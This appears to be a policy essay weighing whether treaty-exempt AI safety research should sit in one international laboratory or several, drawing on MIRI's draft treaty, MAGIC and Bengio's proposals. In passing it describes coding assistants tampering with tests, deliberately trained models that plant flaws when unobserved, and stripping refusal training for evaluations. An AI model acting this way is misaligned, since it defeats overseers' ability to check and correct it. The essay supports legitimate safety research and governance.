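# Confining Dangerous AI Research to One International Laboratory

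## What a research exemption is and why its location matters

A research exemption is a clause in an agreement that permits, for safety purposes, work the agreement otherwise prohibits. No international agreement yet caps how capable an AI system may become, so the clause exists only in proposals. The need for it arises because governments that want to stop dangerous AI systems from being built also want to know how dangerous existing systems are and why training goes wrong. Part of that research involves deliberately building the kind of system the agreement is meant to prevent. One proposal is to permit this work only in a single multinational laboratory. The main alternatives are to license several laboratories or to exempt none.

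### The research in question

Dangerous-capability research draws out and measures an AI system's ability to cause serious harm, for example in cyberattack or biology. In a simple case, testers build a mock version of a small company's computer network, ask a model to break in, and record how many steps of the attack it completes without help. To get a realistic figure, they may first remove the training that makes the model refuse such requests, because a determined attacker would try to do the same.

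Misalignment research is the study of why AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. For example, a programming assistant that is rewarded in training whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the code. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that current models exploit unintended solutions like this despite their developers' best efforts. A researcher who wants to know whether a monitoring tool would catch the cheating needs an assistant that is known to cheat, so they train one to do it.

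There are two fairly strong reasons for an agreement to allow such work to continue. First, the agreement has to set limits, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Without tests, the parties would have to guess where the limits should be, even as methods improved. Second, the restrictions in their draft would hold until conditions improve, and among the conditions they suggest is a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend). If the ban covered all alignment research, the parties could not meet that condition.

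Not all safety research needs an exemption. The same draft allows any research that neither advances general AI capabilities towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) nor undermines verification. Much safety work would be allowed on those terms. The term "exempt research" covers only dangerous-capability and misalignment research that would otherwise be unlawful and goes ahead under the clause. The amount of exempt research depends on where the limits are set.

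### What the limits look like

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automated training process. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model without having to repeat the training. No one can reliably determine a model's goals by inspecting its weights, which is a large part of why misalignment research has to proceed by experiment.

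Training a powerful model takes an enormous amount of calculation on expensive, specialised chips. Drafters can count this calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is a limit on the total number of these operations used to train a model.

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows how such thresholds might work. MIRI is an American organisation that wants a halt because it expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval from the coalition's authorities, who also monitor the training. Below 10^22 they need no permission. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives a further limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is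 additional training of an existing model, for instance to make it better at following instructions or writing code.

These limits are low by industry standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, an openly released model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24, so the draft would forbid training either from scratch. MIRI also cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. A frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, is well over the limit. Existing models would remain in use, so a safety researcher could still examine one, but would need an exemption to train a new model of the same size or to put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into the existing one.

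The draft would enforce the thresholds by requiring anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. An H100 can perform very roughly 10^15 operations a second in training. Running at half that speed, sixteen of them would reach the 10^22 threshold in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^24. So a small unmonitored cluster could break the rules on approval but could hardly break the outright prohibition.

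That gap would close if research on training methods carried on as before. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP would, after a little over four years, achieve what takes 10^24 today. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let actors build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. A laboratory with an exemption to test new training methods may discover some efficient enough to make everybody's thresholds obsolete, and one person can carry that knowledge out of the building.

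### Why the exemption is also a loophole

Suppose an inspector visits a site whose managers say they are doing exempt research. The inspector finds several thousand AI chips, experienced machine-learning engineers, the weights of a frontier model, and records of many experiments in which the team varied the training and noted which version performed best. A prohibited project to build a more capable model would look much the same.

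Safety research can resemble prohibited development in its methods and results as well as its equipment. To measure the worst a model could do in a cyberattack, a team has to make it as good at cyberattacks as they can, and a full record of the study also explains how to build the weapon. Studying whether highly capable models hide their intentions requires having such models. The two kinds of project differ in how the staff and their government intend to use the results, and those intentions can change after an inspector leaves, without anyone moving a chip.

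The word "safety" also has no agreed meaning, so it can't separate permitted research from prohibited research. Wallsten (2026), in *AI Governance*, counts at least four meanings that different communities give to "AI safety", and blames the confusion for summits and legislative proposals that fail to address the same issues. A treaty clause permitting work "for safety purposes" would be just as ambiguous, and a state that trains a stronger model to defend its own networks could invoke it in good faith.

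Scher and colleagues propose to detect hidden research in general by checking chips, methods and people together. Inspectors would watch how large clusters are used and confirm that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist. They would treat any novel method as evidence of restricted research. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which is practical because, by the draft's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But these checks work best when what they uncover has no lawful explanation, and an exemption provides one. At an exempt site, novel methods are expected, and an engineer who says in an interview that she is building a deceptive model is describing permitted work.

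The MIRI draft is one of the stricter proposals, but it also contains exemptions of this kind. Article IV lets the coalition's technical body authorise specialised training runs, such as those for narrow safety purposes, and Article XIII lets it test new models securely so that it can update the thresholds. The draft relies on supervision as its safeguard. For runs above the lower threshold, developers must submit a report with their code, their data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and the technical body can pause a run that alarms it. Authorised safety runs would presumably face at least as much scrutiny. Permission applies to a particular run, wherever the monitored facility is.

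The alternative is to attach the permission to a place. If only one laboratory may carry out exempt research, a deliberately misaligned model or an unapproved training method found anywhere else has no innocent explanation. Inspectors then have to argue about the purpose of research only at that laboratory, though the argument there is as hard as before. Concentrating the research also creates a risk that a dispersed system would spread out, because the host state (the country where the laboratory stands) has soldiers and police closer to the model weights than any other country does. And a covert programme, meaning prohibited work that a state or company hides from inspectors, might never claim an exemption at all. The location of exempt research affects, but does not settle, what Rendall and colleagues consider a key issue with any moratorium, which is whether the parties could verify it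 and, if so, whether states would accept the monitoring required.

### Three choices that separate the proposals

Published plans for an international AI laboratory are hard to compare, because they combine three decisions which have little to do with one another.

The most important feature of such a laboratory is whether it is exclusive. An exclusive laboratory may do what the agreement forbids to everyone else, so it requires a prohibition and some means of enforcing it. A laboratory that works alongside others needs only members and money. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) covers several exclusive designs, which would allow development above a threshold only in one international institution. The threshold is 10^23 FLOP for the proposed Joint AI Safety Laboratory and 10^24 for MAGIC, a proposed multinational consortium, while another plan for a joint laboratory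 defines the limit in words instead of a number. All of these are broader than an exemption for safety research, since they would bring frontier development itself into the institution. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in a blueprint for multinational AI development, propose a non-exclusive design in which a group of "bridge powers" would build frontier models together, with CERN and Airbus as precedents, without requiring anyone else to stop.

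An institution can be a single legal entity and still have sites in several places. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes one civilian development effort that might be physically decentralised. The Center for Future Generations' *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024) sets out a European version with one hub for staff and one to five separate hubs for computing. In a later submission on RAISE, a European Union scheme for AI in science, the Center argues that a concentrated structure matters more as research acquires military or criminal uses, because it allows strict security and graded access. For exempt research, the relevant choice is between a single laboratory, meaning one multinational facility with the sole right to do the work, and a network of laboratories, meaning a small number of authorised sites in different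 places under common rules.

The laboratory might only study models that others have made, or it might also build new ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) assigns these roles to two different bodies. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop advanced systems, while an AI Safety Project would research their safety and might struggle to get adequate access to companies' models. Chatham House, the British policy institute, discusses a safety research body that would have its own data centres but depend on companies for models and training data. Effective access might require the ability to copy a model, which could help the model spread before anyone had tested it adequately.

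A halt would change the choice between a laboratory that only studies models and one that can also build them, because companies would no longer be producing stronger models for outsiders to examine. The first kind of laboratory would work on an ageing stock, while the second would be the only place in the world still developing more capable models. The line between studying and building is also unclear in misalignment research. Most people would count training an existing model to cheat as study, but enough post-training produces what is, for practical purposes, a new model.

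### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Many of these plans are called a "CERN for AI". CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research in Geneva, dates from 1954 and lets its member states share particle accelerators that none of them could have built alone. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, suggested a CERN for AI at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which finds the idea still ambiguous. Such a project might train frontier models, develop socially useful applications or do fundamental safety research, and it might be a central facility, a distributed network or simply a common fund.

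The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has reportedly catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI", and found four broad meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and a joint project to build frontier models. This tally comes from a comment under the essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. The commenter says the comment was written with the AI model Claude, so the exact figures may be unreliable, though the range of meanings is easy to confirm.

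Marcus has argued for a CERN for AI safety. In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, used the comparison for a European AI Research Council that would pool resources. The Center for Future Generations' *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment* presents this as a way to catch up with the United States and China. The same organisation's blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, puts the cost of a European institution for trustworthy AI at €30–35 billion over three years. Science|Business reported that the European Union's science advisers had in mind an institute to help scientists use AI in their own fields, which does not fit any of the four meanings very well. Only the Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit concerned with AI risk, plainly uses the label to mean centralisation. Its version would move frontier training runs into one facility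 and have a separate agency monitor compliance elsewhere.

The comment on the Simon Institute's catalogue adds that almost nobody explicitly argues for combining a pause with a common project. That seems too strong, given the exclusive designs in the treaty review, though most of those go by other names. The CERN analogy is also a poor guide to exclusivity, because CERN has never had a monopoly on particle physics and other countries run their own accelerators without breaking any treaty. A government that endorses a "CERN for AI" has usually endorsed shared spending on research, which doesn't show whether it would agree to close down exempt research everywhere else.

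## The case for one exclusive international laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) openly proposes closing down every rival to MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The plan is far broader than a research exemption, but anyone who wants to confine exempt research to one laboratory also has to explain why there should be only one, and Hausenloy and colleagues try to.

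### How MAGIC would work

Member states would ban any training run above a set amount of computation outside the consortium's own facility. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which they chose to fit the frontier models of 2023. The MIRI draft later set its prohibition at the same figure. Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest a lower threshold, without giving a number, above which national authorities would require reports and audits. AI built for a single domain, such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud, would continue as before. Dozens of models now exceed 10^24 FLOP, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain what would happen to models already in use when the ban began.

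Enforcement would start with cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Each member state would order the providers on its territory to block training runs over the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues expect this to need no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of runs for business reasons and to enforce their terms of service. That is plausible for AI companies that rent their chips, but Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so the state would be asking those companies to report on themselves. Members would also have to check each other's enforcement, perhaps with inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at nuclear sites.

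Controls on renting computing power work only while few actors can afford to buy enough chips of their own. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model in 2023. That number rises as chips get cheaper. Members would therefore keep a directory of advanced chips, and would withhold the chips, their designs and the machines that make them from any state that stayed out or broke the rules. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, thinks such control is still feasible because TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. He also warns that better algorithms and hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few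 years. In 2023 he and his co-authors proposed to keep lowering the computing threshold in response, which would bring more small users under the ban and make it harder to police.

Researchers in the facility would start with models about as strong as the best that already existed, at the time GPT-4. They would first try to match those abilities with a system whose workings people can understand and whose limits they can prove. If they succeeded, they would move on to slightly more capable systems. If they couldn't prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. One candidate design is "cognitive emulation", an AI that reasons in humanlike steps so that its abilities stay predictable. Another keeps an AI's knowledge of the world separate from the parts that plan and act. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for such designs.

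Proof is a very demanding standard. Nobody has proved a frontier model safe in the sense the plan requires, and Miotti wrote in 2026 that no technical solution was in sight for controlling AI vastly smarter than people. If MAGIC had opened in 2023 and kept to its own rules, it would probably still be working on models about as capable as the ones it started with. In practice, it might be more of a laboratory for studying existing models than its mandate suggests.

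The proposed security rules draw on nuclear weapons work. The facility's most sensitive systems would run on specialised, encrypted hardware with no connection to the internet, protected by guards, cameras and biometric locks. Managers would compartmentalise the research so that each scientist knew only part of it. Staff would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", similar to the IAEA's monitoring, according to the paper, of the finances, psychological fitness and personal ties of scientists at nuclear facilities. They would sign non-disclosure agreements, which they could be imprisoned for breaking, and non-compete clauses to keep them out of similar AI projects after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, as evidence that such secrecy can hold even with about 130,000 employees at its peak, although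 Soviet spies did infiltrate it.

Hausenloy and colleagues want the laboratory to be somewhere politically and geographically neutral. Their example is Singapore, because of its technical expertise, stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. Any country could join, but membership would not bring access to the most advanced research. They see a conflict between inclusion and security, which they resolve by seeking as many states as possible for the moratorium while admitting few people to the laboratory.

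Other members would benefit first from narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Discoveries cost almost nothing to share, so every member could have them. If the laboratory later produced safe general-purpose systems, members would divide the profits.

Hausenloy and colleagues expressly set aside whether governments would agree to the plan and what laws the ban would need. Their case for MAGIC is about what governments should build once they have decided to stop everyone else. They sketch one route, in which the United States and a few other countries stop advanced training at home and later turn their national bans into a treaty. Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out draft articles for a moratorium, drawing on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons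 Convention. The draft supplies some of the missing law, but it isn't evidence that any state would sign.

### Why oversight would have to be in one place

Hausenloy and colleagues give their central argument in a single paragraph. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

Premise 1: An advanced AI system can acquire dangerous abilities while it is still in training.

Premise 2: Tests on the finished model therefore come too late, so overseers must watch throughout training and be able to abort it.

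Premise 3: Oversight that close is possible only if all the work happens in one centralised facility.

Premise 4: Oversight in one facility protects nobody if developers elsewhere can train equally powerful systems.

Conclusion: Advanced development should take place in one facility, and states should ban it everywhere else.

They reject plans that rely on auditing finished models because of Premise 1. They point out that governments do not wait for somebody to engineer a biological weapon before regulating it. To show that AI abilities take developers by surprise, they quote Anthropic's chief executive, who said that a company has to release a model to a million people before it discovers some of the things the model can do. This suggests that tests on a finished model can miss a lot. But it is also a problem for Premise 2, because overseers who watch a model in training would presumably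 miss the same things. A laboratory that never released its models would also lose the chance to discover those abilities through public use.

The argument depends most on Premise 3, because someone could accept that overseers must watch every training run and still want the runs spread across several sites. The MIRI draft works roughly like this, with inspectors at each monitored facility. Hausenloy and colleagues assert Premise 3 more than they argue for it. They also allow a fallback of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which makes little sense if close oversight strictly requires one.

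Advocates of a single laboratory have a better argument for a monopoly, based on the "safety tax", which is the ability or money a developer gives up for a safer design. They admit that none of the designs they mention could compete with an ordinary model trained on more computing power. If two developers are racing, the one that chooses the safer design falls behind, and both know it. A developer with no rivals can choose it without losing a race. This argument is fairly strong, and it holds even if tests on finished models turn out to work well.

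The argument that a single laboratory would prevent racing supports a single management, but not necessarily a single site. Teams at two sites under the same director would have no more reason to race each other than teams on two floors of the same building. Advocates of a single site need a further argument, for instance that one perimeter is easier to guard or that violations elsewhere become easier to prove.

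Premise 4 has lasted best. Miotti, one of MAGIC's three authors, now runs the campaigning non-profit ControlAI. In his 2026 essay, he argues that even if one brilliant scientist found a solution, nobody could stop another company or country from rushing ahead. He concludes that governments should ban the development of superintelligence, but does not mention the exempt laboratory that MAGIC paired with a ban. He may still support one, since the essay is short and written for general readers, and a ban on superintelligence would leave room for exempt research on weaker systems. An earlier plan associated with him, *A Narrow Path*, would first prevent superintelligence for 20 years and then build international institutions. One reader took the plan's core to be a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and referred to its laboratory as GUARD.

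### Hogarth's island and the joint laboratory

The idea of an isolated place for dangerous AI predates MAGIC. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups who soon afterwards became chair of a British government taskforce on AI, proposed a metaphorical "island" in a Financial Times essay in April 2023. *Why Creating an ‘Island’ for God-Like AI Might Not Be the Best Approach* (2023), a blog post, describes the island as a place where developers could experiment with AGI under controlled, supervised conditions. Longreads' summary of the essay, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), says Hogarth feared AI beyond human control or understanding, and urged companies to cooperate, invest more in alignment research and accept some government oversight. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the essay, and MAGIC resembles the island in many ways but adds a treaty and a threshold.

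Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had imagined something similar in the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. His version was a Manhattan Project on an island, with pay competitive with top hedge funds. Pay is a practical matter that gets little attention in MAGIC's design. Hausenloy and colleagues expect exclusive resources, reputation and funding to attract the best people, yet they ask recruits to accept surveillance of their private lives and restrictions on their next job. A moratorium would help recruitment by removing the most attractive alternatives, but it might also persuade good researchers to leave the field.

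Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy offer a more recent plan in *A Joint International AI Lab*, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published in October 2025. They weigh the advantages and drawbacks of countries collaborating on advanced AI in a joint international laboratory against those of a single country pursuing it alone through a domestic "AGI Manhattan Project". They then work through the joint laboratory's functions, governance and security, and want it to have contingency plans for detecting and responding to global security threats from advanced AI development.

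*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a national programme in 2024. It also cites the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that keeping model weights from determined states may be impossible without government help. Either a national or an international laboratory could bring that help, so the need for it doesn't favour the international one. The international laboratory has an advantage only if foreign governments behave differently when they are part of it.

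Goldstein and Salib, writing in Lawfare in April 2025, explain why they might. The United States and China could in principle end their race by sharing their best models, but either could secretly withhold a better one. A joint laboratory would solve this so long as it remained the best in the world, because a country would then gain little from a secret programme. That laboratory would have to stay ahead, whereas MAGIC would start from existing models and stop whenever it couldn't prove the next one safe. A covert programme could overtake such a slow laboratory, so MAGIC depends much more on catching violators.

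The plans also differ on who should belong. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* (2026) focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, and compares it with an American government project, regulated private companies and a global project under the United Nations. Such a coalition would leave out China, which Hausenloy and colleagues name as a possible champion of MAGIC. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* builds on MAGIC but starts from the premise that states facing dominance by a rival may decide to cripple its AI projects. Under that plan, an international organisation would concentrate most frontier computing in a few secure facilities.

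Cass-Beggs and colleagues use Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens under the strictest containment, as a model for governance. *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan and the Need for Governance* (2025), an essay on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, draws the same comparison for AGI research and recommends cutting that research off from outside networks. The comparison supports strict rules better than it supports one exclusive laboratory, because dozens of laboratories around the world meet the Biosafety Level 4 standard.

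### A laboratory for exempt research alone

All the laboratories described so far would build advanced AI. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 discussion paper by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, is the closest published proposal to the narrower idea. It would confine very high-risk AI to an international joint laboratory and prohibit extreme-risk AI altogether, but it sorts AI by level of danger, not by whether the work is safety research. Nobody appears to have proposed the narrower version in these terms, so any detailed account of it has to be pieced together from parts of the published designs, with inference filling the gaps.

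Confining dangerous-capability research to one laboratory would need a different argument from MAGIC's, which rests on the claim that tests on finished models come too late. Dangerous-capability research consists largely of such tests, so the claim applies only when researchers train something new, such as a deliberately misaligned model. For everything else, an advocate would have to argue that a single laboratory would keep the models and methods contained, and that nobody outside it could give a lawful reason for doing the same work.

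Suppose a university team has written a tool to catch programming assistants that hide sabotage in their code. To test it, they need a strong assistant that hides sabotage. They would first have to establish whether they need the laboratory. They could lawfully train a small model for the test, but they would need an exemption to post-train an existing large model beyond the MIRI draft's limit.

Dangerous-capability research might also need methods that a treaty would restrict. *Article VIII* of the draft treaty that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts several kinds of research, including work on better methods for creating frontier models. A team that used ordinary methods to produce a saboteur model would not break that rule, but a team that first had to invent a way to make the model better at long programming tasks probably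 would. Teams would often face this problem, because the techniques that get the best performance from a model in a test can also make it more useful.

Applicants would also include AI companies, government testing institutes and the treaty's own technical body. MAGIC's criteria for selecting staff, which cover expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and a spread of nationalities, would work well here. Its non-compete clause would be a problem, because a company researcher who came for six months could not return to a similar project afterwards, and most AI jobs involve similar projects. Unless the laboratory relaxed that rule, it would have to rely on permanent staff to carry out outsiders' proposals.

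A committee independent of the applicants would approve each experiment in advance. It would ask whether the team could answer its question with a weaker model, what result should halt the work, and whether the team would delete the model at the end. Requiring both American and Chinese approval, as the MIRI draft does for larger training runs, would reassure each government that the laboratory wasn't working for the other. It would also let either government block research for bad reasons. A state whose intelligence service used a certain method of cyberattack might not want a multinational staff measuring how well models perform it. Majority voting would prevent a single government from blocking research, but then the laboratory could train a model that one of the major powers considered too dangerous.

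The laboratory would not develop frontier models of its own, so it would have to obtain them from others. It could download openly released models, but for the strongest closed ones, companies would have to hand over the weights and their governments would have to let them. Miotti recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its abilities in cyberattack, and that after the company released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, the American government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models. The laboratory would want to test exactly these models, but a government that will not let foreigners use a model is unlikely to let a multinational staff hold its weights, unless the agreement overrides the country's export rules. The coalition that Brundage prefers, which would admit companies as well as countries, might ease the handover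 by giving the companies a say in how the laboratory protects their property.

Even a modest laboratory for exempt research would be able to do the prohibited work. At the 2025 prices MIRI cites, a thousand H100 chips would cost about $31 million. Running at half speed, they could complete 10^23 FLOP of post-training in under three days, reach the 10^24 threshold in a little over three weeks, and train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 from scratch in about three months.

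When the experiment ended, the university team would want to take home the tool and a measurement of how often it caught the sabotage. The misaligned model would stay behind or be deleted. The measurement could probably leave, but releasing the tool is riskier, because anyone who has it can train a model to evade it. Hausenloy and colleagues give another example of a finding that could be dangerous to share. Researchers might learn to get the same ability from a smaller model, and someone who applied that method to the largest models would make them much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet all research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states. Strict vetting could make safety findings less persuasive, however. If the laboratory announced only that a common training method produces deceptive models, outside developers would have little way to check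 the claim, and some would ignore it.

Members of the narrower laboratory would receive less than MAGIC promises. It would produce warnings, test results and safety methods, but no medicines or profits. States that refused to join would probably get much of this information anyway, because a warning about a dangerous training method does the most good when every developer hears it.

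## The case for several laboratories under common rules

If only one laboratory were allowed to do the research, no outsider could repeat its experiments, and nobody else could lawfully continue the work if the host state took over the laboratory. A network of laboratories is meant to avoid both problems.

The best-known argument for using several laboratories is in Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposes a group of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. They would build AI to defend people against "rogue AI", his term for powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended it to. He does not present these laboratories as an exception to a ban, so only part of his argument applies to research exempted from one.

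### Bengio's network

Bengio expects regulation to fail sometimes, because some countries will have weak rules, some companies and armies will cut corners, and criminals will ignore the law. He therefore wants a "Plan B" of defensive AI that is more intelligent than the AI it has to fight. The research would have to stay secret, because attackers could design around a defence they had read about, and any advance in AI capabilities from the work could help the wrong people.

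This secrecy creates a new danger, because a few people would control very powerful AI that outsiders couldn't inspect. Bengio proposes spreading the laboratories across several democracies. If one country turned authoritarian, or one laboratory accidentally built a rogue AI, the others would have AI of similar strength to oppose it. That works only if no laboratory gets far ahead, so the laboratories would share their progress with each other but withhold much of it from everyone else. He also expects separate teams to make faster progress by trying different approaches.

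Each laboratory would be independent of its government, although governments would provide most of the money. Bengio rejects for-profit laboratories because investors would push for market share and against sharing discoveries. Governments might want to use the research for military or economic dominance, so they would negotiate the funding together and rule out those uses. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. It would also work with a global body that included non-democracies. Bengio wants the laboratories to be independent because one strong authority over all of them would be a single point of failure, but an umbrella organisation that handed out the computing power could become that authority.

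Bengio's argument about a balance of power mostly doesn't apply to exempt research, because laboratories that only studied existing models would have no superior AI with which to oppose a rogue one. Even if they had such an AI, the balance would depend on defence being about as easy as attack, and Bengio says in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would not trust defensive AI alone to be a "silver bullet".

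His argument about political takeover applies much better. If the host state seized the only laboratory, it would have a monopoly on exempt research, whereas with three laboratories the other two could carry on. But the state would still get any model weights held in the laboratory it seized and, if the laboratories had shared their work as Bengio wants, much of the others' research too.

Bengio still worries about concentrated power. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he lists it as one of three new kinds of catastrophic risk, along with destructive chaos caused by weak actors and loss of control to rogue AI. After Anthropic alone chose who could use its Mythos model, he told Fortune (2026) that it made no sense for private individuals to be "deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else".

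He may have moved slightly towards favouring fewer sites. He co-wrote the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which suggests a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, because a laboratory needs a critical mass of talent. But that plan concerns competitive frontier models, and because it has 29 authors, it may not match his own preference exactly.

In 2025 he also founded LawZero, a non-profit that is something like one member of the network he proposed. It is developing an AI system to monitor other AI systems. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will help it open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero is publicly funded and works in two countries, but it is one organisation with no counterpart to check its results. Bengio also wants international rules.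 In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he compares AI to nuclear weapons and calls for treaties.

The membership of Bengio's network would be a problem for an exemption. In October 2025, he was still urging Canada to build and regulate AI with like-minded democracies (Hemmadi, 2025). A treaty that bound China could hardly limit the exemption to democracies, so at least one site would probably have to be in China or in a country that China trusts.

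### Two designs that allow more than one centre of research

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a fallback, citing Bengio. They concede that centralising safety research could be inefficient and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. Each laboratory would therefore choose its own scientific direction. They warn of "further tradeoffs for security and control" but don't say what these are.

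The hardware could be in one place while the researchers worked elsewhere. A "compute bank", for example, would be a central stock of computing power that people used remotely while its operators monitored them. Five teams could pursue five research programmes on the same chips without each needing its own copy of the weights. This arrangement would have much of the scientific variety of five laboratories and most of the security of one. It would still be vulnerable to the host state, which could cut off the four foreign teams at any time.

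*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, another paper Bengio co-wrote, describes an AI Safety Project that would have no monopoly at all. It would be a large institution like CERN or ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, with its own engineers and computing power. AI companies would provide models by agreement and continue their own safety research. A prestigious project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they may be most useful, so they could hold posts at both. To limit leaks, the project would divide up sensitive information and control how each researcher could use a model.

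According to the paper, some research, such as developing tests of dangerous capabilities, needs only remote access to a model. Studying a model's inner workings requires the weights, but an older and less sensitive model may be good enough. This makes a network more practical, since several laboratories could do part of the work without each holding a copy of the newest weights. These options don't help with the most sensitive experiments, such as removing a model's refusal training or making it deceptive, which require either the weights or permission to retrain the model remotely.

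### What government institutes do together

Governments already run institutes that test AI models for dangerous capabilities. No treaty forbids this work, so it isn't exempt research in the strict sense, but a treaty might well restrict some of it. In April 2024, the United States and Britain agreed to develop safety tests together, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). The American institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on safety feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is roughly the right kind of joint work, although it falls far short of building a misaligned model together.

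Later in 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya but not China, prepared for the first meeting of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) explains why such institutes might withhold much of what another laboratory would need to repeat an experiment. An institute can share its testing software at little risk. It would be more reluctant to share a model's architecture, or its own techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, because a rival could use them to build stronger AI. Test results on cyberattacks may affect national security, and companies may be less willing to provide models if they expect the results to circulate. Adan and colleagues suggest that institutes might share methods for testing national-security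 risks only where their governments already exchange intelligence.

National institutes also depend on government policy, which can change. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* reports that in 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would evaluate American and "adversary" AI systems. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure, which put the British institute's early access in doubt. The administration reversed this policy in October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain's AI minister, asked whether the new arrangement would last, said that anyone relying on another country's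 technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Having several laboratories offers little protection against a country withholding its models if they all get their strongest models from that country. A treaty could require the country to supply every laboratory, but a single international laboratory would need the same promise.

### One experiment under three arrangements

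Suppose a team wants to know whether ordinary safety training removes deception or just teaches a model to hide it better. They take an existing large model and train it to write sound code when it sees signs that someone is checking, and to plant small flaws otherwise. They then apply standard safety training and count the flaws the model still plants. The post-training would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the MIRI draft's limit, so the team would need an exemption.

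If a model's flaws almost disappear after safety training, the training may have worked, or the model may have learned to recognise the test. A second team with its own tests could help to find out which. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that changing the prompts in an evaluation can significantly change how a model performs, which is a good reason not to trust one team's result.

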